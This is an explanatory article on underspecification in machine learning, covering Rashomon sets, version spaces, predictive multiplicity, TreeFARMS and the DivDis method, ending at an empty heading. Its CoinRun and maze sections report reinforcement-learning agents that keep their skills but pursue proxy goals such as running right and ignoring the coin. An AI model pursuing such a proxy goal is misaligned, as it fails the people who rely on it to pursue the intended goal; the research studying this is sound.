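# Training diverse models to enumerate the hypotheses a dataset supports

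## What training data leaves open

More than one rule often fits the same training data, and these rules make different predictions on some new inputs. Ordinary training returns a single model, and its training score is the same whichever rule it follows. Researchers call this underspecification. Methods such as DivDis, D-BAT and Ridge Rider train several models that fit the same data but behave differently on other inputs, so that people can compare them before relying on one.

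### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual example is a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for pictures of cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on cows at the beach because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced DivDis, uses a stricter version, with cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A classifier that uses only the animal and one that uses only the background then both score 100% in training, but they disagree on a cow in the desert, which the first labels "cow" and the second "camel".

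Something like this happens with real systems. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. A cow in a pasture came back as "cow" with confidence 0.99; for a cow on a beach the top tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and no cow. They also trained a network on wildlife photographs from fixed, motion-triggered cameras. It misclassified 19% of new images from the cameras it had trained on and 41% of images from other cameras in the same region. (Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the two error rates to 8% and 20%. The ratio did not shrink, so the surrounding scenery is probably not the whole explanation.)

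In the cow example, pictures with the right answer attached are labeled data, and pictures without answers are unlabeled data. The training loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A standard run is a single training run that only reduces this loss, with no term that rewards diversity. A hypothesis is any rule, goal or reward function that fits the training data, and two hypotheses differ if they give different outputs on some new input. The background is a proxy, meaning a feature or goal that matches the intended one throughout training but can stop matching it later.

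Complete correlation means that the proxy and the intended feature agree on every training example. This is harder than the case Arjovsky and colleagues had in mind, where perhaps 80% or 90% of the cows stand on grass. In their case, a classifier that uses only the background gets the remaining cows wrong, which raises its training loss. Under complete correlation there are no such cows, so this classifier and one that uses the intended feature can both reach a loss of zero.

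The grass example also differs from cases where a proxy improves the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the best-scoring model has to use the ink. Using the grass brings no such gain, because the animal alone is enough for a perfect score. The training data lack the pictures that would distinguish a classifier that uses the animal from one that uses the grass.

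### Why held-out data cannot separate them

Researchers normally test a trained model on labeled examples held out from training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, they also show cows on grass and camels on sand, so both classifiers score 100% again.

A larger test set from the same source does little to distinguish two hypotheses that both fit the training data. Suppose the classifier for each hypothesis errs on at most 1% of pictures from that source. Wherever the two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2% of the pictures. Adding held-out pictures makes the estimate of each error rate more precise, but the hypotheses differ on very few of those pictures.

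The standard practice of shuffling data can make matters worse by discarding information about which patterns hold across groups. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This removed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. In the cow example, keeping the groups separate would help only if they differ. If photographers in every country photograph cows on grass, comparing countries won't show that the grass is incidental.

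Distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs between training and use, separates the hypotheses. In the camera study, the 19% figure was itself a held-out score, from other days at the same cameras, and it did not predict the 41%. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that validation within the training domain is not a reliable way to pick a model for use outside it. It also warns that in an underspecified problem, a good score on one new setting may be an accident.

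### The agent version: CoinRun

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions by collecting reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward comes from the coin. A program can generate unlimited levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing moves.

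In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) express the ambiguity as two reward functions. *R* gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and *R′* gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level. The two give the same reward on every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" are perfectly correlated there, and the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best for both.

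In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. An agent that walks into a monster or gets stuck has failed through lost capability instead. The reward was correct, since agents received it for collecting coins and for nothing else.

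An agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

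Besides "get the coin" and "go right," the training levels also fit a third hypothesis, "go to the wall at the end." Langosco and colleagues tested for it by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate at the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

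Training data can leave the goal open even when the proxy and the true goal are not perfectly correlated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Suppose the total reward per level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with that policy. How large ε is in real training is an empirical question. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in their experiments by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

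### Why new random seeds often return the same hypothesis

An obvious way to look for alternatives is to train again with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary ensemble is a set of models trained independently on the same data with different seeds, usually to average their predictions. One might hope that some members would be animal classifiers and others background classifiers.

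However, the runs differ only in their seed, so they share an inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture, its pretraining and its optimizer to favor some solutions that fit the data over others. A well-studied example is simplicity bias, where standard training tends to find simple models.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong simplicity bias can be. They made pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so that either half predicted the label well. After training networks on these pictures, they shuffled one half at random among the pictures. Shuffling the digits made the predictions of all four architectures they tried useless, but shuffling the photographs had no effect. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since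 one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In a synthetic variant, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right, but small networks still used the simple one and scored about 95% on new data.

Ensembles did not solve this problem. Those that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained on their synthetic data still used only the simplest feature. Lee and colleagues instead found that, on a toy problem with three informative inputs, each independently trained model used a roughly equal mix of all three. The two outcomes are about equally unhelpful for seeing the alternatives, because the members of each ensemble are nearly identical. The behaviour in CoinRun was also consistent across seeds.

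But the seed sometimes matters. D'Amour and colleagues found that training pipelines that differ only in seed can produce models with distinct shortcuts. The clearest case in reinforcement learning is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which trained 100 agents, differing only in seed, to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others still went for the gem. The paper's explanation is that an agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and which one it ends up using is arbitrary.

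These findings are compatible if seeds mainly determine what the inductive bias leaves open. A digit is much simpler than a photograph of a truck, so every run learns the digit. The red and green channels are about equally easy to learn, so runs split between them. Even then, training with many seeds is an inefficient way to find rare hypotheses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

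### Two separate questions

Everything that follows depends on keeping two questions apart. Which hypotheses does the data allow? And which one will a standard run adopt?

Suppose someone has proved that, in the cow example, the animal classifier and the background classifier both fit every training picture. This establishes something about the pictures and what the network can represent, but not which classifier a standard run will produce. The two need not be equally likely. If the colour of the ground is much easier to learn than the outline of an animal, nearly every run may produce the background classifier. The list of allowed hypotheses is very useful to someone who wants to choose the animal classifier and deploy it, but anyone who has already trained one model in the ordinary way and wants to predict what it will do in the desert needs to know which hypothesis it learned.

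The hypothesis a model adopts also does not reveal the others that the data supports. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Someone inspecting that agent would have little reason to suspect that its training data also supported the goal "get the coin".

Training data can allow several rules without determining which one a model adopts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind language models) to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training strings perfectly: "equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses" and "properly nested". The rules give different labels to a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers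 in the wrong order. All 270 models were trained on the same distribution and reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, but they handled the ambiguous strings differently. One-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting.

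Some one-layer models followed neither of the two simple rules that fit the training data. They labeled the training strings correctly but classified the ambiguous strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that gets half of the "false" training examples wrong. A person who had listed the two simple rules would not have predicted this.

Training an agent on a single coloured object similarly leaves open whether the goal is "go to this colour" or "go to this shape". The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes with a different set of objects and found that shape tended to influence their choices more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept favouring features of the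 first, even features the second lacked, so two agents with the same final training task can pursue different goals.

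## The set of models that fit the data equally well

Long before deep learning, researchers described the hypotheses a dataset allows as a set. Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) calls a hypothesis consistent if it labels every training example correctly. The version space is the set of all consistent hypotheses within a chosen class.

The version space in the cow example is small enough to write out. Suppose the class contains only rules that depend on which animal a picture shows and what ground it stands on. There are four combinations, and the training data cover two of them, cows on grass and camels on sand. A consistent rule can give either label to a cow on sand and either label to a camel on grass, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules are consistent. These are the animal rule, the background rule, a rule that outputs "cow" only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass, and a rule that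 outputs "cow" if at least one of these is true.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, derive the same kind of count for causal models built from yes-or-no variables. If *m* input combinations are missing from noise-free data, 2 to the power *m* hypotheses fit it perfectly, so 20 missing combinations leave more than a million. More data reduces the number only if it includes a missing combination.

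### Allowing a little error

A version space excludes any rule that gets even one training example wrong. If someone mislabels one cow on grass as a camel, all four rules get that picture wrong and the version space is empty. Later work therefore kept every model whose loss is close to the lowest.

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many equally good models the "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) recounts one of his experiments. Breiman retrained a neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. He worried about explanation because, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) puts it, a statistician cannot determine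 which of many different but equally good models generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a precisely defined set. Choose a class of models, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set, or near-optimal set, contains every model f in the class for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(f₀) + ε.

The reference is usually the best model available, but it could be a flowchart that a hospital already uses. To measure how much accurate models depend on a particular variable, Fisher and colleagues scramble the variable, divide a model's loss afterwards by its loss before, and look for the smallest and largest ratios in the set. If the smallest ratio is well above 1, every accurate model depends on the variable, whereas a smallest ratio of 1 means that at least one does not.

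Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), measured the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the near-optimal set divided by the volume of the whole model class. They also gave conditions under which the set must contain a simpler model, so people can know one exists before they look for it.

Papers define the tolerance ε differently. Fisher and colleagues add it to the reference loss, others multiply the reference loss by 1 + ε, and Lee and colleagues, in the DivDis paper, cap the loss itself at ε. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the measured loss, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of test examples. The tolerance has to be large enough to include models that score worse only by chance, but small enough to exclude models that are really worse.

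### Grouping models by their answers

The near-optimal set for a neural network is infinite, and most of its members differ in ways that don't matter. Lee and colleagues reduce it by grouping together all near-optimal functions that agree on every input in a chosen unlabeled set. Each group is then identified by a list of answers, one per input.

With *n* unlabeled inputs and *q* classes, there are at most *qⁿ* lists, and therefore at most *qⁿ* groups. Ten pictures of cows and camels allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, and 100 pictures allow at most about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The true number is lower, since a near-optimal model cannot mislabel most of the cows on grass, and some model classes cannot produce every list. But a sufficiently flexible network could produce a great many lists, including arbitrary ones, such as a list that labels every second desert cow a camel.

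Rules that depend only on the animal and the ground produce at most four lists, however many pictures there are. Lee and colleagues are right that grouping typically makes the set much smaller, but nearly all the remaining lists are arbitrary patterns that no one would think of as a rule. Any method that looks for disagreement has to find the few natural rules among them.

Grouping can also merge rules that people would want to keep separate. If the unlabeled pictures all show cows on grass or camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule produce identical labels and fall into one group.

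### Measuring the disagreement

A large set of near-optimal models may not matter much if its members nearly always agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much they disagree, both relative to a baseline model that someone intends to use. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one other near-optimal model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single near-optimal model contradicts the baseline.

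Suppose the near-optimal set contains three of the rules from the cow example, and there are ten pictures:

| Pictures | What they show | Animal rule | Background rule | "Cow" only if cow and grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| 5–7 | camel on sand | camel | camel | camel |
| 8–9 | cow on sand | cow | camel | camel |
| 10 | camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |

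If the rule in the last column is the baseline, the animal rule contradicts it on pictures 8 and 9, and the background rule contradicts it on picture 10. Discrepancy is 20% because no single rule changes more than two answers, and ambiguity is 30% because three pictures get a different answer from at least one other rule. If the animal rule is the baseline instead, ambiguity is still 30%, but discrepancy rises to 30% because the background rule disagrees with it on all three pictures.

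Marx and colleagues computed both measures on training examples, where all the rules in the cow example agree. They prove that discrepancy on these examples is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, a general form of the 2% limit for held-out pictures. When the correlation is complete, the measures are informative only on inputs from outside the training distribution.

Marx and colleagues studied a much noisier problem, predicting rearrest from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. The best linear classifier got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. Among linear classifiers whose error was at most one percentage point higher, they found one that reversed 17% of the best classifier's predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one classifier in the set.

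They got these figures without listing the set. For each person, an optimization program searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed their prediction. If that classifier's error was within the tolerance, the person counted towards ambiguity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls methods that compute such extremes directly "enumeration-free".

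Marx and colleagues also tried the method most people would try first, training 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights and comparing the good ones. They found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. All the models came from one way of fitting a linear model, and they missed most of the disagreement that linear models allow.

Both measures count final answers, so they treat a model that gives "cow" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 49% as contradicting each other. Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity uses the probabilities instead. For a single input, it works as follows:

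1. Give each near-optimal model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Find the probability distribution that is closest on average to the models' outputs, using Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure, here in bits, of how far one distribution is from another).
3. Choose the weights that make this average distance as large as possible, and call the result C. The capacity is 2 to the power C.

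Capacity is 1 if all the models output the same probabilities. It equals the number of classes if every class has a model that gives it a probability of 1. Hsu and Calmon compare three models that give one class probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 with two models that give it 0.85 and 0.10. The capacities are about 1.01 and 1.37, so the smaller set has more disagreement.

### Listing every good decision tree

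For some simple models, we can find the entire near-optimal set. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and labels it according to the answers. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless lists all the near-optimal trees for several real datasets, using an algorithm called TreeFARMS.

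A tree's score is its training error plus a small penalty for each leaf, and lower is better. TreeFARMS first calls an existing solver to find the best possible score. If that score is 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, the set contains every tree that scores 0.22 or less.

The algorithm then builds trees piece by piece. At any stage some leaves are final and others might still split. TreeFARMS adds the errors in the final leaves to the penalty for all current leaves, and assumes that the unfinished parts will make no errors. If even this optimistic score is above 0.22, no way of completing the tree can bring it into the set, and the algorithm discards all of them at once. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, for example, a partial tree with five leaves that already gets 18% of the examples wrong cannot score better than 0.23. (A tighter version also counts errors that no tree can avoid, which occur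 when examples with identical features have different labels.)

TreeFARMS outputs the complete set, stored compactly enough that users can search it or draw trees from it at random. Training error can take only about as many values as there are examples, and there are often far more trees than that, so many trees and parts of trees share a score. TreeFARMS compresses the set by storing those with the same score together. This compression is needed because the set can be very large, with 10¹² trees in one setting on COMPAS.

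With the full list of trees in the set, Xin and colleagues could check how much of it other methods find. On the small benchmark Monk2, TreeFARMS found 10⁸ trees in about 46 seconds. BART, a Bayesian method that samples trees, found 488 distinct ones in the same time. Other common methods found around 20,000. Most of the trees these other methods found, including BART's, were not good enough to be in the set.

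Finding 10⁸ trees does not mean finding 10⁸ hypotheses, because two trees can apply the same splits in a different order and make the same prediction on every input. In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) let near-optimal trees vote on which examples are worth labeling, and they warn that minor variants of one tree can dominate the vote.

Later methods need less computation to list the trees. Nguyen and colleagues use a faster exact algorithm called SORTD. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee of finding every tree, but regularly recovers almost all of the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory.

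### What researchers do for neural networks

None of this carries over to neural networks. TreeFARMS requires a finite number of trees, errors that take few values, and a way to rule out a tree before it is complete. A network's weights are continuous, and changing one by a tiny amount usually keeps the loss within the tolerance, so the list of qualifying networks would be infinite. There is also no obvious equivalent of a partial tree, since it is hard to tell from half the weights how well the full network could fit the data.

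Fisher and colleagues said that for neural networks, even computing the range of how much equally good models rely on a variable was an open problem. Recent papers still treat finding the full set of such networks as out of reach. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for visualizing these sets, reports that complete lists exist for decision trees and generalized additive models (sums of separate functions of the inputs), but only incomplete samples exist for neural networks.

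The usual substitute for the full set is to train many networks and keep the ones that fit well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an "empirical Rashomon set" and notes that it contains only models the chosen training procedures can reach. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) also approximates the set with a finite number of models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) fine-tunes one pretrained model with many seeds and keeps 100 versions within 0.03 of the lowest error. All 100 start from the same pretrained weights, so any bias from pretraining affects all of them.

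Dropout takes less compute. It switches off random parts of a trained network, and each choice of parts gives a slightly different model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that this is 20 to 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining, and derives how the amount of dropout affects the loss for standard feed-forward networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also recommends dropout because it takes little compute. But the variants all come from one trained network, so they probably wouldn't include a model that relies on the animal if the original relied on the background.

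Some methods try to make the models differ. For each class, Hsu and Calmon adjust a trained network's weights to raise the probability of that class on a single input until the loss reaches the limit. They prove that one model per class can be enough to capture the whole capacity for any one input. In their experiments, this method found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starts. It still underestimates the capacity, and the models that disagree most on one input need not correspond to any general rule.

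Another approach uses networks that first predict concepts people can name, then choose a label from those concepts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps such networks if they are within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference in both label and concept accuracy, and compares which concepts each relies on. This comes closer to comparing rules, but only rules that can be expressed in the supplied concepts.

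### Equal scores, different failures

The best-known evidence that near-optimal networks behave differently comes from D'Amour and colleagues. In 2020, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so test scores gave almost no reason to prefer one copy to another.

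The researchers then gave the networks stress tests, which are inputs designed to reveal behavior that ordinary test data do not. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points. Ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

Similar accuracy can also hide differences. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points between copies, yet two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. (Accuracy on ObjectNet was only about 26%, so much of this may be disagreement between two wrong answers.)

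D'Amour and colleagues call retraining a conservative test because it does not exhaustively explore the set of near-optimal models. Retrained models may agree only because they share an inductive bias.

In a recent example, Khanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink color tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When they edited a single digit so that its color and shape no longer matched, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which color-based labels disagreed with them.

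### A set has no probabilities

Neither the version space nor the near-optimal set specifies how likely training is to reach each member. Several of the methods above weight the members for other purposes, but a standard training run need not follow these weights. Drawing trees uniformly from the TreeFARMS output treats every tree as equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to trees with lower loss, at a rate they tune, while Rashomon capacity uses whatever weights produce the most disagreement. The Rashomon ratio has the same limitation. For continuous models, it assumes a uniform prior, so equal volumes count equally, as Zuin and Veloso (2025) note in *A 6 or a 9?*.

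D'Amour and colleagues give a small example in which we know the full set of models that fit the data but not how probable each one is. A simple model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Infections from a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grow at 0.2 per day, as do those from a disease with β = 0.7 and D = 2. If unchecked, the first disease would infect about 94% of the population and the second about 51%.

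Gradient descent starts from a guess for D and stops at one of the many pairs that fit the data. When D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting guesses from different distributions, they got different distributions of forecasts, even though the data and the set of equally good pairs stayed the same.

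## Training heads to make independent predictions (DivDis)

If training with new seeds keeps producing similar networks, a term that encourages difference can be added to the training loss. DivDis (Lee et al.) does this with a single network that makes several predictions for each input. Its first stage, "diversify", trains several hypotheses together, and its second, "disambiguate", selects one, usually with a few new labels.

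### One training step

A DivDis network has a shared body and several heads. The body turns an input into a list of features, and each head is a small output layer that turns those features into its own class probabilities. Most of the experiments use two heads.

Training needs two sets of inputs. In the cow example, the labeled set contains cows on grass and camels on sand. The unlabeled set comes from the setting where people will use the model, and it also includes some cows on sand and camels on grass. Each step goes as follows:

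1. Feed a batch of labeled pictures through the network and compute each head's cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the head gives the correct label a high probability.
2. Feed a batch of unlabeled pictures through the network and record each head's probabilities.
3. For each pair of heads, compute the mutual information of their answers on the unlabeled batch. This measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's.
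4. For each head, compare how often it predicts each class on the unlabeled batch with how often that class should occur.
5. Adjust the body and all the heads together to reduce a weighted sum of these quantities.

The full objective is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

Here fᵢ is head *i*, ŷᵢ is its prediction, CE is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. The first term uses only labeled data and the other two use only unlabeled data. The mutual information is itself a divergence,

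MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)),

between how often each combination of answers really occurs and how often it would occur if the two heads answered independently.

The third term is needed because a head can have zero mutual information with every other head by always predicting the same label on unlabeled pictures. Such a head could label the training pictures correctly and still predict "cow" for every unlabeled one. If the expected shares p(y) are half cows and half camels, the third term equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for this head. The user must choose p(y), and the label shares in the training data are the natural choice if the new setting is likely to have similar shares.

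### Why independence and not opposition

Lee and colleagues argue against penalizing the heads whenever they agree, because a head can disagree with another on every unlabeled picture by inverting its answers. Both heads would then use the same feature, and we would learn nothing new from the second.

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabeled data:

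| Picture | Animal head | Background head | Inverted background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| cow on sand | cow | camel | cow |
| camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |
| camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

The mutual information of two heads is the sum of p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] over every pair of predictions (a, b) that occurs. Each head here predicts "cow" half the time, so p(a) p(b) is always 1/4.

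- **Animal head and background head.** All four pairs of answers occur, each with probability 1/4. Every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0.
- **Two background heads.** Only "cow, cow" and "camel, camel" occur, each with probability 1/2. Both ratios are 2, so the sum is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2, or about 0.69.
- **Background head and its inverse.** Only "cow, camel" and "camel, cow" occur, again with probability 1/2 each, and the sum is again 0.69.

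So two heads that always disagree get the same penalty as two heads that always agree. The animal and background heads disagree on only half the pictures, and they get the lowest possible penalty.

The version space for this example also contains the rules "cow only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass" and "cow if the animal is a cow or the ground is grass". The mutual information between these two rules is about 0.08, and each has about 0.22 with the animal rule or the background rule. Of the six pairs among the four rules, only the animal and background pair has zero mutual information.

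A neural network can represent many more rules than these four, and some odd pairs also reach zero mutual information. Suppose two heads both label cows on grass and camels on sand correctly. On the other pictures, one predicts "cow" when the animal faces left, and the other predicts "cow" when the animal is lying down. If the four combinations of direction and posture are equally common, each head predicts "cow" half the time, all four pairs of answers are equally common, and the mutual information is 0. Nothing in the objective favors the animal and background rules over this pair, so if training finds them, it is presumably because they are easier for the network to learn.

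Heads can also reach zero mutual information by making uncertain predictions. For each picture, the published code multiplies the two heads' probabilities, then averages the products over the batch. A head that gives every unlabeled picture a 50% chance of being a cow therefore has zero mutual information with any other head. Its average prediction is also split evenly between the two classes, so the third term doesn't penalize it. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, criticize DivDis for not penalizing such uncertainty, which they suggest can leave heads with a blend of two rules. Their method, ACE, trains heads to disagree confidently, but only on some of the unlabeled inputs.

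### Points on a plane

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a square. The training points came from the upper-left quarter, labeled 0, and the lower-right quarter, labeled 1. Any vertical, horizontal or upward-sloping line through the center separates the two classes. The unlabeled points covered the whole square.

For about the first 100 steps, two heads learned similar boundaries, and their cross-entropy fell while their mutual information rose. After that, both quantities fell, and the heads' boundaries diverged until each head relied on a different coordinate. Lee and colleagues describe the loss on their project page as a repulsive force between functions.

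The boundaries of 20 linear heads together spanned the range of lines that fit the training data, including the diagonal. This set is unusually easy to cover because the lines differ mainly in angle. In a harder version, the researchers added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so the rule based on it no longer fit the training data perfectly. One of two heads still learned that rule.

### Birds on the wrong background

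The main image test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched picture from the training data, so bird and background were completely correlated. They used the original validation pictures, which contain all four combinations, as unlabeled data.

The metric was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. A classifier that perfectly identified the background instead of the bird would score 0%, because it would get every mismatched picture wrong. Average accuracy would hide much of this failure, because the classifier would still get every matched picture right.

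They compared DivDis with an ordinary ensemble and with their own implementation of an earlier diversity method. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) introduced that method, which trains a set of models with a penalty when their outputs respond similarly to small changes in the input. Every method had two members or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
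| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then select the best member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row gives the ordinary ensemble the same selection step as DivDis, which adds about one percentage point. Selection can't help much when neither member has learned to use the bird. Removing the third term of the objective lowered DivDis's score only to 77.5%, so most of the gain comes from the mutual information term.

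The size of the gain depends on the setup. Lee and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% for a single ordinary network on this task, far below their ensemble. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reran the published code on a different build of the dataset, without the random image alterations that DivDis normally uses in training. They found a smaller but still large gap, with 70.5% for DivDis and 30.1% for ordinary training.

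Both results rely on a network body pretrained on ImageNet. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues got 81.3% with a pretrained body and 28.9% with one trained from scratch. This gap makes sense because the heads are linear classifiers on shared features, so no head can use the shape of a bird unless the body already represents it in a usable form.

DivDis no longer has the best score on this kind of task. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds with a 100% correlation, using models pretrained on both images and text. But its method is meant to produce a classifier that ignores the background, whereas DivDis is supposed to return the background rule too.

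It is less clear that DivDis does return it. Worst-group accuracy on birds measures only the better head. Daniels and colleagues checked both heads on the standard Waterbirds data, where a few training pictures do break the correlation. One head identified the bird correctly 91.0% of the time on average, with a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%. The other identified the background only 72.9% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the best version of ACE. Someone who examined the second DivDis head would get a rather blurred picture of the background rule. (The exceptions in the training data penalize a pure background classifier, which may explain part of this, but ACE had the same exceptions.)

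### Other images and text

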